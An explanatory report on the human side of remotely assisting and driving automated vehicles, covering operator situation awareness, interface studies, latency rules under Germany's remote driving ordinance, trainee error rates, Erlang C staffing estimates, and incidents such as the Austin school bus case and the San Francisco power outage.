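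A short replay of the seconds before the car stopped could restore some of the missing history and, in this case, might show the courier leaving the van. A workstation needs both a map of the surrounding streets, to help the operator see where the car is, and video, to show what is close to it. However, every extra display takes time to read. Participants in an earlier test of a similar workplace at DLR found its information overwhelming in places, and some thought one monitor would be enough. An operator therefore has to learn which sources to check first for each kind of request and when to stop looking.

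### Measuring what the operator has understood

Endsley also developed the best-known way of measuring situation awareness. The researcher freezes a simulator without warning, blanks the screens and asks the operator questions. For the van, they might be "Where was the nearest cyclist?", "Was anyone in the van?" and "Would the bus have reached the van before the car had passed it?" The researcher then marks the replies against the simulator's record. Scoring the three levels separately helps to find the cause of a weakness. An operator who does not know where the cyclist was may need a better display, while one who knew but failed to foresee the conflict needs practice in anticipating hazards.

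The test needs enough questions that a person is unlikely to score well by guessing. If each question has two possible answers, someone who only guesses will get at least six out of ten right in 38% of attempts, but at least 20 out of 30 right in only about 5%. An assessor therefore has to freeze several scenes per person to get a meaningful score.

The method has two main drawbacks. It tests memory, but a competent operator may deliberately look up some details on the screen when needed instead of memorising them. It also cannot be used with real vehicles in traffic. A variant leaves the displays on and times the answers, so a quick correct reply counts as good awareness even if the operator had to look.

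Schrank and colleagues used a cheaper method, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, in which participants rate themselves after each trial. On scales from 1 to 7, they rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they could supply. The score is:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

The lowest possible score is 1 − (7 − 1) = −5, and the highest is 7 − (1 − 7) = 13. The table compares trials that had no listening task to trials that had the harder listening task.

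| Request | Time from acceptance to completion, no second task | Same, harder listening task | SART, no second task | SART, harder listening task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle: give clearance | 33 s | 34 s | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| Parked vehicle: set waypoints | 51 s | 54 s | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Closed road: choose a route | 46 s | 54 s | 7.4 | 5.9 |

Participants took about a minute to accept and resolve the request about the parked vehicle. Times were significantly longer with the harder listening task than with the easier one, but not significantly longer than with no listening task. Everyone started with the trials that had no second task, so practice may have hidden some of the slowing caused by listening. Self-rated awareness fell more clearly, by an average of 1.65 points. Schrank and colleagues concluded that participants still had sufficient awareness, but recommended that someone else handle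 work such as talking to passengers.

The recommendation is sensible, but the ratings are weak evidence that participants understood the scenes. A person who has overlooked a cyclist has no reason to give a lower rating. The formula also lowers the score when a situation demands more attention or the person has less to spare, even if understanding stays the same. Participants had already practised all three requests with the experimenter, so they were familiar with them in a way a real operator would not be. The researchers timed participants on the requests but did not score whether their decisions were right. The study does show that qualified newcomers can learn the routine after a short introduction.

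### Judging and replying

Once the operator understands the scene, they have to decide what the car should do and tell it. If they only have to approve an action the car proposes, the main ability they need is judgement, including knowing which rules the car may break and when. If they have to supply the route, they also need to use the controls precisely.

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of guiding a car through simulated road works. The 23 participants had no experience of remote operation and worked with one monitor and a view from above. In path planning, the participant clicked on one of up to three routes offered by the software. In waypoint guidance, the participant clicked a series of points, which the software joined up. In trajectory guidance, the participant drew the path by dragging the mouse. The car controlled its own speed and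 avoided collisions, but it did not check that the path it followed led out of the road works.

Requests arrived one, two, three or four at a time, and participants had 120 seconds to deal with all of them. Each car had to travel 600 metres. At the initial zoom level, this took at least three inputs with path planning, seven with waypoints and ten with drawing.

| Method | Workload (20-point scale, lower is better) | Usability (0 to 100, higher is better) |
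|---|---|---|
| Path planning | 6.1 | 82 |
| Waypoint guidance | 8.0 | 65 |
| Trajectory guidance | 9.7 | 58 |

Participants preferred path planning, and with it their cars strayed about a quarter less from the middle of the lane over the same distance. They missed more requests when more arrived at once, and the increase was steepest when they had to draw the path. Drawing a path takes time, even for a participant who is good at it, and the other cars have to wait.

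Colley and colleagues also report that participants were most satisfied with two requests at once, but this appears to be a misreading, because a lower score on their satisfaction scale is better and one request scored lower than two.

Some participants asked for functions that the program already had, such as reversing the car or jumping to the end of the planned path, even though all of them had practised until they felt confident. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether they knew the tool. An operator who does not know that the car can reverse may call out a recovery crew when the car only needs to back up.

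Choosing from a list is quick because the software has already worked out the options, but it makes the operator dependent on them. In the road works, at least one of the suggested paths was always suitable. The DLR workplace also displayed a suggested action with each request, such as giving clearance. In the Swedish study, the truck proposed a route round the bathtub and the participant could accept or decline it. One participant felt that the only way to solve a situation was to trust the system, despite wanting more information first.

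None of these three studies measured how often people approve a bad proposal, which is probably the most dangerous error at this step. The research on complacency suggests this error will occur, because people with competing tasks check a reliable system less. A test would have to include some requests where the proposed route is wrong, or where the puddle hides a hole, and count how many the operator rejects. It should also count how often the operator rejects good routes, because otherwise a person who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

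### The school bus in Austin

The clearest public example of a wrong reply is the Austin incident that Koopman uses in his argument about safety-critical assistance. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account of the incident, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, on 3 March 2026.

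At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. The street has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no barrier between the two directions. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the signs that fold out from the driver's side, were extended. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation.

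A Waymo car with nobody on board, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, this time in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, and there was no crash.

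The account does not explain why the agent answered "No". The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published the account, which does not describe what the agent could see, how long the reply took or what training the agent had. It is too early to blame inattention, poor video or the design of the screen.

Whatever caused the error, the question combines two judgements, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so designers cannot tell from a "No" which of them the agent rejected. Two separate questions would make an error easier to trace.

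The wrong "No" was also the more dangerous error, because it sent the car past children who were boarding a bus, while a wrong "Yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting. For questions like this, operators should have an "I can't tell" answer that keeps the car where it is, and a centre could ask a second person to confirm any answer that releases the car.

The incident was one of several. Waymo had told the US road safety regulator in December 2025 that it would recall 3,067 vehicles to update their software, and the school district reported another case on 14 January. Much of this concerns how the cars themselves behaved, and the number of incidents does not show how often remote assistants were involved.

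### Watching the result

After replying, the operator has to check that the car does what the operator intended. Wolf and colleagues' scheme lets the operator stop watching at any time. The typical error is to stop as soon as the car sets off, which in the van example is just as the car enters the oncoming lane. It would be better to require the operator to keep watching until a specific event, such as the car's return to its own lane. The car in the ROADS simulator displayed a message when it could continue without help, which gives the operator a definite point at which to stop watching.

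Watching is useful only if the operator can still intervene. An operator who sees the bus approaching faster than expected needs a stop command within reach and enough practice to find it without searching. Colley and colleagues list the lack of a quick way to delete a path and stop the car as a weakness of their program. Even with a stop button, the delay on the wireless link limits how late an operator can act.

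The operator also has to recognise when to stop trying to solve the problem remotely. If the car refuses two routes in a row, a third attempt may only lengthen the queue behind it, and sending a field operator may be quicker. None of the simulator studies tested this judgement, because participants could resolve every request from the desk.

### Closing the case and writing it down

Once the car has passed the van, the passenger no longer needs help, but the van is still there. If the operator closes the case without telling anyone, the next car in the fleet may stop in the same place and send the same request. In the Swedish study, several participants expected to get the cause removed or to pass the problem to someone who could, and to warn other road users. The simulator gave them no way to contact roadside assistance, which they said they would need. An operator therefore has to tell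 a colleague the location, the cause and what still needs doing.

Operators may also have to respond to a collision. According to the NTSB, after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing what the student reported as minor injuries, a remote assistance agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. Wolf and colleagues assign most emergencies to the fleet manager, but say that an operator connected to the car when an accident happens should report it, call for help if necessary and document it. Anyone who answers requests therefore needs to be able to make an emergency call about a place they know only from a map and a video feed.

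The last step is to record the call. A useful record includes the car's reported reason for stopping, the times of the request, acceptance and reply, what the operator saw and answered, and what the car did next. The software can store much of this by itself, but the operator has to add what only a person knows, for example that the van's driver was absent or that the operator was unsure about the cyclist.

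The typical error is to record only that the car is moving again. By that standard, the Austin request would have counted as a success, because the car drove on and hit nobody. The school bus had its own cameras, and the school district reported the incident. Most wrong answers will not be caught this way, so a centre that wants to find them must have somebody compare the operators' answers in a sample of closed requests with the recorded video.

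## Driving a vehicle through screens

An operator sometimes has to drive a stuck car when neither an approval nor a clicked route gets it moving. Other services use remote drivers from the start. Vay, a Berlin company, runs a car-sharing service in Las Vegas with cars that people drive from an operations centre. The desk there has a steering wheel, pedals and column switches, with three screens in place of the windows. A remote driver has to work without several things that an ordinary driver relies on.

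### What the screens leave out

A driver in the seat judges depth partly from the slight difference between what each eye sees, and partly from the way near objects shift against far ones when the head moves. An ordinary screen provides neither cue. Leaning doesn't change the picture on the screen either, so a remote driver behind a parked van has to move the car to see more, where a driver in the seat could lean over to see past it.

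A narrow picture also weakens the sense of speed, which comes largely from movement at the edges of the view. Germany's remote driving ordinance, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), therefore sets minimum sizes for the view. For cars and light vans, the forward view must cover at least 210 degrees horizontally and 40 degrees vertically. The station must also play sound from the street that the driver cannot switch off. The viewpoint may be in the middle of the car and as far forward as the windscreen, so the picture need not match the one the driver learned to drive with. If the driver cannot clearly see the edges of the car, the display must mark them.

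The loss of felt motion matters most for braking. A driver in the car feels their body press into the belt and adjusts the pedal without thinking. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) describes how Vay's station displays braking and cornering forces on the screen, so the remote driver has to look for information that a driver in the car can feel. The German ordinance requires controls that help the driver feel brake pressure and steering resistance. Such a pedal lets the driver feel how hard they are pressing, but not how quickly the car is slowing.

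Driving through screens can also make some people nauseous, because their eyes see movement that their inner ear does not sense. This is known as simulator sickness or cybersickness, and the ordinance makes it a compulsory training topic.

Because of latency, the picture is slightly old when it appears, and the command takes time to reach the car. A driver who turns the wheel and sees no response tends to turn it further. Both movements then take effect, the car swings too far, and the driver overcorrects the other way.

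### The arithmetic of delay

The ordinance distinguishes two delays. Glass-to-glass latency is the time between the camera capturing an image and the screen showing all of it. Command latency is the time a command takes to get from the control at the desk to the part of the car that steers or brakes. Together they must not exceed 0.2 seconds unless the operating company takes extra measures.

Europe's Rail's *D38.2 Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (2026) reports a European trial in which people remotely drove trains to their parking tracks. In most runs, glass-to-glass latency, the delay between the camera capturing an image and the screen showing it, was 0.15 to 0.2 seconds. Under the German latency limit for road vehicles, that would leave at most 0.05 seconds for the command.

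The ordinance turns delay into a distance that the German text calls *Fahrtverzug*. This is how far the vehicle travels outside the driver's control because of latency, and "blind distance" is a reasonable English name for it:

blind distance = speed × total delay

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second, so a delay of 0.2 seconds gives 2.78 metres. When the delay rises above 0.2 seconds, the station must alert the driver and calculate a lower speed that brings the blind distance back to what it would have been at 0.2 seconds:

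adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ current delay

With a delay of 0.25 seconds, the driver has to slow from 50 km/h to 40 km/h in a way that suits the traffic.

| Total delay | Blind distance if the car stays at 50 km/h | Adjusted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 s | 2.78 m | 50 km/h |
| 0.25 s | 3.47 m | 40 km/h |
| 0.30 s | 4.17 m | 33 km/h |
| 0.40 s | 5.56 m | 25 km/h |
| 0.50 s | 6.94 m | 20 km/h |

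The station must also display the total stopping distance, which is the sum of the reaction distance, the braking distance and the blind distance. Suppose the driver takes one second to react and the car brakes at 7 m/s². At 50 km/h with a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car needs 13.9 + 13.8 + 2.8, or about 30 metres. At 40 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds, it needs 11.1 + 8.8 + 2.8, or about 23 metres. Slowing down therefore more than makes up for the extra delay, because braking distance falls with the square of the speed.

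The blind distance that the rule allows depends on how fast the car was already going, so a car at 80 km/h may keep 4.44 metres while a car at 30 km/h may keep only 1.67 metres. If the delay is still 0.25 seconds once the car has slowed to 40 km/h, the station has to calculate again from 40, which gives 32 km/h, then about 26. Read literally, the rule makes a car with a lasting delay slow down step by step instead of settling at a new speed. A driver who understands this will start looking for a place to stop as soon as the first warning appears.

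The formula also includes only the car's own movement. If the car and an oncoming vehicle are both travelling at 50 km/h, the gap between them closes by 5.6 metres in 0.2 seconds. A remote driver who judges a gap from the picture has to allow for both vehicles' movement.

### How much delay a driver can manage

The Swiss federal roads office, FEDRO, funded a project to find out what remote driving needs in practice. On a test track, operators steered a delivery vehicle from Loxo and a shuttle from the Bern University of Applied Sciences through a slalom at several fixed delays. Zumkehr, Scherwey and Hanachi (2026), in *Sicherer Betrieb fahrerloser automatisierter Fahrzeuge*, report that the vehicles stayed stable and precise at up to 6 km/h with delays from 0.11 to 0.85 seconds. The operators found high delays demanding but thought people could manage them with training.

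In Sauvain's interview in *When no one is behind the wheel*, the project's leaders add that operators could still manoeuvre at 1 to 1.25 seconds, but had to concentrate more. They know of no tested concept for higher speeds, so they cap the speed at 6 km/h and use remote driving only to free a vehicle that cannot free itself.

At 6 km/h with a delay of 0.85 seconds, the blind distance is 1.4 metres, half of what the German rule accepts at 50 km/h. Yet the German formula would immediately cut the speed from 6 km/h to 1.4 km/h. A low fixed speed cap seems more practical for short manoeuvres round an obstacle, and the German rule makes more sense for a car travelling with other traffic.

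Two other tests show why limits should not be copied from one vehicle to another. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found that a test vehicle took up to 0.75 seconds to follow a steering command, and judged the system safe below 20 km/h from about four minutes of recorded driving. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports results for lane changes at walking pace, averaged over three attempts. On a sloping road surface with a 0.5-second delay and no steering assistance, a wheel ended up 15 centimetres over the lane border. With assistance, the deviations were much smaller.

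| Test | Speed | Delay | Blind distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zumkehr and colleagues | up to 6 km/h | 0.85 s | 1.4 m | Stable in a slalom |
| Sauvain | up to 6 km/h | 1–1.25 s | 1.7–2.1 m | Possible with more concentration |
| *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* | below 20 km/h | up to 0.75 s (steering) | up to 4.2 m | Judged safe |
| *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* | 4.3 km/h | 0.5 s | 0.6 m | Wheel over the lane border |

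The only clear failure came at the shortest blind distance. Blind distance is a good measure of how late drivers react to something ahead, but it does not predict how well they will steer, which also depends on the vehicle, road surface and lane width.

A constant delay is probably easier to handle than a changing one, because a driver can learn to steer early by a fixed amount. The slalom used constant delays, and Zumkehr and colleagues list variable latency among the problems that still need work. In the train trial, the connection usually held, but nobody could drive the train remotely during a music festival with 17,500 visitors next to the test site.

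### What drivers get wrong in city traffic

The best evidence from real streets comes from two studies of Vay's drivers in Las Vegas. They cover much the same period, and Ole Hans, who works in Vay's safety department, led both, so neither is independent confirmation of the other. The cars drove only in daylight and dry conditions, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph (56 km/h).

Hans and Adamy analysed 14,292 kilometres driven remotely by 25 trainees aged 22 to 44. A safety driver sat in the car and could take over by steering or pressing a pedal. The safety driver took over 183 times because of a remote driver's mistake, or about once every 78 kilometres. This count excludes takeovers caused by technical failures or other people's errors.

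In 104 cases, the remote driver would have made other road users react, though not with an emergency manoeuvre, or would have committed a minor offence such as failing to stop at a stop sign. Another 22 cases were more serious, such as running a red light. Minor damage to the car was likely in one case and significant damage in another. These ratings are judgements of what would have happened if the safety driver had not intervened.

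The categories of error included braking late for signs, failing to stop as a light turned red, and drifting out of the lane. Another category was labelled "impatient" but covered failures to react in time to other road users or obstacles. An instructor would need to know whether a driver was taking risks or saw a pedestrian too late on the screen, because the two problems need different help.

Other evidence also suggests that braking is difficult for remote drivers. Of 19 remote drivers questioned, 11 described it as challenging, more than for any other manoeuvre. In a separate dataset, 20 drivers braked harshly 558 times over 2,644 kilometres, or once every 4.7 kilometres. Harsh braking meant a deceleration of at least 2.5 m/s², which is firm but far from an emergency stop. When drivers braked late for a stop sign or red light, the car had been travelling at more than 12 mph (19 km/h)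 in 89% of cases, and nearly all of these events ended in a sudden stop.

Drivers with more practice described ways of compensating. One lifted off the accelerator a few metres before it seemed necessary. Another lined up a box on the screen with the stop line. Harsh acceleration is a less reliable sign of poor skill, since the experienced drivers did it more often, perhaps because they were more confident.

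Interventions fell steeply over a driver's first 400 kilometres and then levelled off. Drivers with less than 200 kilometres of experience needed significantly more interventions than those with 200 to 500 kilometres, even though the less experienced drivers drove more slowly, averaging 19 km/h against 23 km/h. Drivers with 200 to 500 kilometres and those with 500 to 800 kilometres did not differ significantly in interventions.

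Some of this improvement may come from who stayed in the programme. If all 25 drivers had completed the stretch from 500 to 800 kilometres, they would have driven a total of 7,500 kilometres, but the group drove only 4,665. If weaker trainees left early or progressed slowly, the later figures would look better even if no driver had improved.

Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025), in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, followed 14 drivers over 24,222 kilometres. Abrupt braking, accelerating and steering became less frequent up to about 600 kilometres. Average speed rose over the first 300 kilometres and levelled off at 21 to 25 km/h from about 400 kilometres. The drivers differed a lot from one another, and the small sample makes these trends uncertain.

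Neither study had the same people drive an ordinary car on the same streets for comparison. Drivers inside the car also brake late for stop signs, so the studies show that remote drivers improve with practice, but not how much harder screens make driving.

### First the system, then the streets

Vay assesses each trainee's starting level, then trains them in two stages. In the first, the system stage, trainees combine theory classes with driving lessons on private ground. They get used to the delay, practise special manoeuvres, learn what to do when the connection weakens, and experience the car's automatic minimal risk manoeuvre. Once they can control the car there, they move to the second stage, driving on public roads with a safety driver on board.

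In the area stage, trainees learn the streets where they will work, including where traffic is heavy, which junctions are complicated and where the network signal is weak. Remote drivers in an earlier study said that local knowledge helped them concentrate on driving. A driver who knows that the signal drops under a certain bridge can slow down before reaching it.

Hans and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the area stage of training. Ten drivers without it drove about 1,670 kilometres, and 13 drivers with it drove about 1,833. The drivers with it steered harshly to the left once every 110 kilometres, compared with once every 19 for the others. They also braked harshly less often, but about as hard when they did.

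The trained group drove on only 9 kilometres of street, covering each stretch about 200 times on average. The other group's area had 1,767 kilometres of street, more than the total distance they drove. The researchers accept that the difference in area size may skew the result. Repeatedly driving the same few streets might have produced much of the difference in results without any training.

They also compared two versions of the area stage. In the detailed version, trainees studied every road section and its possible hazards, while in the scenario version they practised typical situations. Drivers from the detailed version braked less often and less sharply, averaging 2.89 m/s² against 3.08 m/s². But people with more than 500 kilometres of experience drove 77% of the distance in the detailed group and only 9% in the scenario group, so experience could explain the difference. The researchers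 recommend scenario training in general, with detailed preparation for difficult places such as the Las Vegas Strip. This is sensible because nobody can study every street in a large city, but the comparison is weak evidence for it.

### Taking over and handing back

DLR distinguishes continuous remote driving, as at Vay, from event-based remote driving, in which an automated vehicle requests a remote driver only when it cannot continue. The operator then has to take over a car they were not already driving.

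If the car has stopped, the driver has time to take in its surroundings before setting off. Under the ordinance, remote driving may begin only after the system has checked itself and the data connection, the driver has logged in and confirmed that they are ready, and the station has established that they are fit to drive. These checks do not show whether the driver knows what is around the car, so it would be sensible to require the driver to look at every camera view and identify the nearest hazards before touching the pedal. The driver should also check that the wheel at the desk matches the angle of the car's front wheels, since otherwise the car may turn sharply as it sets off.

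When a remotely driven vehicle has put itself into a minimal risk condition, German law allows remote driving to resume only after somebody has identified and dealt with the cause. In the Swiss tests, the vehicles made emergency stops for harmless things such as branches and plastic bags. Operators then either steered round the object or drove over it at less than 1 km/h. Both methods worked, but driving over a bag is safe only if the operator has identified it correctly.

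A moving car is much harder to take over. In *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, the law firm CMS imagines an automated delivery van that reports uncertainty at roadworks. The remote driver takes over for a few seconds, steers past the roadworks and hands control back to the van. But if the driver needs 20 seconds or more to judge other cars' speeds, as the video viewers did, a van at 50 km/h will travel at least 278 metres in that time. The van must either drive itself safely over that distance while the driver studies the scene, or stop first.

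*A Survey on Remote Operation of Road Vehicles* (Amador, Aramrattana and Vinel, 2022) describes a harder variant, in which an operator who is only monitoring sees trouble ahead and takes over without a request from the vehicle. The vehicle gives no explanation, and the operator may have been looking at another one a moment earlier. Unless the operator has been watching the vehicle continuously, ordering it to stop is probably safer than steering it.

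A typical error when handing control back to the automated driving system is to let go before it has taken over. For a moment nobody is driving, though each side's signals may suggest that the other is. The driver should stop the car or hold it steady in its lane, within its operational design domain, then request the change and wait for confirmation. Even after confirmation, the driver should keep their hands on the controls until the car has shown that it can continue.

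Remote driving can also fail partway through a drive, for example because the picture becomes too poor. In the Swiss scheme, a person at the scene then moves the vehicle with a remote control from less than 6 metres away. The remote driver therefore needs to stop somewhere a colleague can reach.

### What to ask of a remote driver

*Research Needs in Teleoperation*, a report from the German institute BASt, sets two conditions for remote work. People must be able to do the task well from a distance, and the individual operator must have the skills and fitness for it. Some problems fall under the first condition. For example, even a well-trained driver can't react to a child who steps out during the delay, so the German ordinance requires the car to have its own emergency braking system.

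The clearest requirement is that the remote driver can stop at a chosen point without harsh braking, from the highest speed the service allows, with only the screen and pedals to go by. A requirement for lane keeping needs to state the delay as well as the speed, because a driver who can hold the lane at a delay of 0.1 seconds has not shown that they can do so at 0.25 seconds, or when the delay keeps changing.

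Besides knowing about latency, drivers should be able to see the delay rise, estimate roughly how much it lengthens the stopping distance, and slow down without surprising the car behind. If the delay continues, they should stop in a good place before the vehicle has to stop itself. The drivers new to the train system, who had trouble estimating braking distances, responded by driving more defensively. That is a good habit to teach, as long as drivers do not go so slowly that other traffic overtakes dangerously.

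Drivers also need to recognise the early signs of cybersickness and hand over before it affects their driving. Few will do this if they lose pay for it, and the requirement only works if the centre has somebody on standby to take over.

The 400 to 500 kilometre figure is useful for planning how much supervised practice a trainee will need on a system like Vay's. It should not be the pass mark, because drivers learn at different rates and the figure comes from driving one type of car in dry daylight. A driver who moves from a small electric car to a truck, or from wide streets in Nevada to a European old town, should have to demonstrate braking, lane keeping and local knowledge again.

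## How many vehicles one operator can look after

A remote driver can drive only one vehicle at a time, and German law allows no more. An operator who answers requests from vehicles can look after many, because the vehicles drive themselves between calls. The number depends on how often the vehicles call and how long each answer takes. The number also affects the skills the operator needs, since someone who deals well with one blocked car may do badly when six cars call at once.

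### A first estimate

Researchers who study how people control groups of robots use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can handle. They calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a machine can work without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person then has to spend on it.

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If a driverless car runs for 59 minutes and then needs help for one minute, the fan-out is (59 + 1) ÷ 1 = 60. A remotely driven car needs constant attention, so its neglect time is zero and its fan-out is 1.

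The result is an upper limit. An operator could handle sixty cars only by working every second of the shift, with each car calling just as the operator finished with the one before. The formula leaves out breaks and the time needed to switch attention from one street to another. Planners can also easily set the interaction time too low by counting only the reply. It has to include understanding the scene, watching the car until it is back in its lane and writing the record.

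### What random calls do to the estimate

With 60 cars that each ask for help once an hour, one request arrives per minute on average. If the requests come at random, no car calls in 37% of minutes, and three or more call in 8%. An operator cannot use the quiet minutes to answer requests that have not arrived yet, so a queue forms even when there are enough staff for the average load.

Call centres plan for this with the Erlang C formula, which dates from 1917. Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, applied it to driverless fleets. The load, a, is the number of minutes of work that arrive per minute. If each request takes a minute, which is about what the DLR participants needed to guide a car round a parked vehicle, then a = 1. For m operators, the calculation is:

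T = (a^m ÷ m!) × m ÷ (m − a)

share of cars that wait = T ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(m−1)/(m−1)! + T)

average wait = share of cars that wait × handling time ÷ (m − a)

Here m! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m. With two operators, T = ½ × 2 ÷ 1 = 1, so the share of cars that wait is 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1), or a third. The average wait is ⅓ × 60 ÷ 1 = 20 seconds. With three operators, one car in 11 waits, and the average wait falls to just under 3 seconds. A single operator would have no spare time to clear a backlog, so the queue would keep growing.

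| Vehicles | Operators | Vehicles per operator | Time operators are busy | Cars that wait | Average wait, all cars | Average wait, cars that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 30 | 50% | 33% | 20 s | 60 s |
| 60 | 3 | 20 | 33% | 9% | 2.7 s | 30 s |
| 60 | 4 | 15 | 25% | 2% | 0.4 s | 20 s |
| 600 | 14 | 43 | 71% | 17% | 2.6 s | 15 s |

Goodall describes the average wait as covering only cars that queue, but his formula also counts cars that are answered at once. The difference matters to passengers, because with two operators they either get an answer immediately or wait about a minute. Goodall also mentions a common call-centre target of answering 80% of calls within 20 seconds. Two operators would just miss it, at 76%, and three would reach 95%.

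The model assumes that requests arrive independently and that handling times vary widely, with one request in 20 taking more than three minutes. If every request took exactly a minute, the average wait would be about half as long. The model also assumes that any operator can take any request, in order of arrival, and that every car waits until somebody answers. However, in the letters that Aurora (2026), Waymo and five other companies sent to Senator Markey, Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers, so its queues should be shorter than the model predicts.

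Waiting time is very sensitive to handling time. If the average request takes 90 seconds instead of 60, two operators are busy three quarters of the time, and the average wait rises from 20 seconds to nearly two minutes. With three operators it rises from 3 seconds to 14. Half a minute of hesitation per request can therefore cause long waits when the team is small, yet it would be easy to miss in a training exercise with one car.

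### Why large centres need fewer people per car

A larger fleet needs fewer operators per car for the same average wait, because in a large group of operators it is likelier that somebody is free when a car calls. In the table, 14 operators give 600 cars about the same average wait as three give 60 cars. Goodall's estimate for the whole United States is an extreme case. He assumed that every car was automated and asked for help once in 397 hours, a rate he took from Waymo's 2018 test reports for lack of a better measure. At five minutes a request, the fan-out is about 4,765. His staffing figures work out at about 4,500 vehicles for each operator on duty at the busiest times, which is close to that limit.

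A centre gets this benefit only if its operators can replace one another. Waymo certifies its agents separately for each type of request, and only a US-based team of its most experienced staff handles collisions and contact with the police. Suppose that four operators serve the 60 cars, but only two hold the certificate needed for half the requests, and those two take no other requests. Each pair then has its own queue, and the average wait rises from 0.4 seconds to 4 seconds. That delay is harmless here, but the same split could cause harmful delays in a busier centre. The number of operators who hold each certificate therefore affects waiting times as well as training costs.

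### What companies report

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, although no agent watches 43 cars. Each agent answers a request, usually within seconds, then returns to a common pool to wait for the next, which may come from any car. Waymo's letter to Markey treats operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential but includes both the number of agents and the fleet size.

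The workforce is much larger than the number of people on duty, because keeping 70 desks occupied around the clock takes at least 294 people working 40 hours a week each. The 70 people on duty include staff who deal with collisions and towing, and the 3,000 vehicles presumably include some that are parked or charging. The ratio is also out of date. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 by October but gives no new count of agents.

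The Chinese company WeRide reported 40 vehicles per operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, but only three in Saudi Arabia. Pony.ai, also Chinese, reported 20. These figures come from Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), which cites a newsletter that followed the companies' calls with investors. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule.

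These numbers do not show which company's cars need the least help. One company may count every operator it employs and another only those on duty. A fleet in a new city may need more staff because the software is less reliable there, a regulator demands it, or the fleet is too small to share operators efficiently. A comparison would require the number of requests per hour and the time each one takes, which the American companies have not disclosed.

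### When all the cars call at once

Suppose every car in the 60-car example asks for help four times as often. Four requests then arrive each minute and the three operators can clear only three, so the backlog at first grows by about one car a minute. The growth slows only because a waiting car cannot send another request. The backlog levels off at about 15 cars, a quarter of the fleet, each standing still for about five minutes at a time.

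The larger centre does much worse. Its 14 operators can clear 14 requests a minute, but 40 now arrive. The backlog levels off with about 390 of the 600 cars stopped, each for nearly half an hour. The large centre was efficient because its operators had little idle time, but that left them little spare capacity to absorb a surge. A company that raises its ratio from 20 cars per operator to 43 may therefore see no change on an ordinary day but much longer delays during a surge.

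Goodall also modelled a surge of a million extra automated cars on the road during a terrorist attack. He found that 57% of requests would have to wait during the busiest hour of the night, and that the average wait across all requests would be 8 seconds. This is reassuring only for the surge he chose, which adds about 6% to national traffic at that hour. He also assumed that each car would ask for help no more often than usual.

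On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came faster than agents could answer them, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion.

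The overload took hours to develop. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, testified that the cars coped at first and that requests built up as the outage continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reports. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), Waymo told a newspaper at 4 p.m. that it was still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, and at 6 p.m. the company paused the service.

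The county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports that, as a result, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two cars themselves. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Accounts differ on how many cars stalled. SFCTA reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, a Russian-language summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. The figure is more plausible as a count of stops, because one car could stop repeatedly and Waymo had only about 2,500 cars at the time, spread over several cities.

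CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives another cause, a 5G mobile network failure that cut the cars off from their centre. This may have happened in some streets, but a car without a connection cannot send a request, so the failure does not explain why so many requests arrived. Waymo has consistently blamed the requests.

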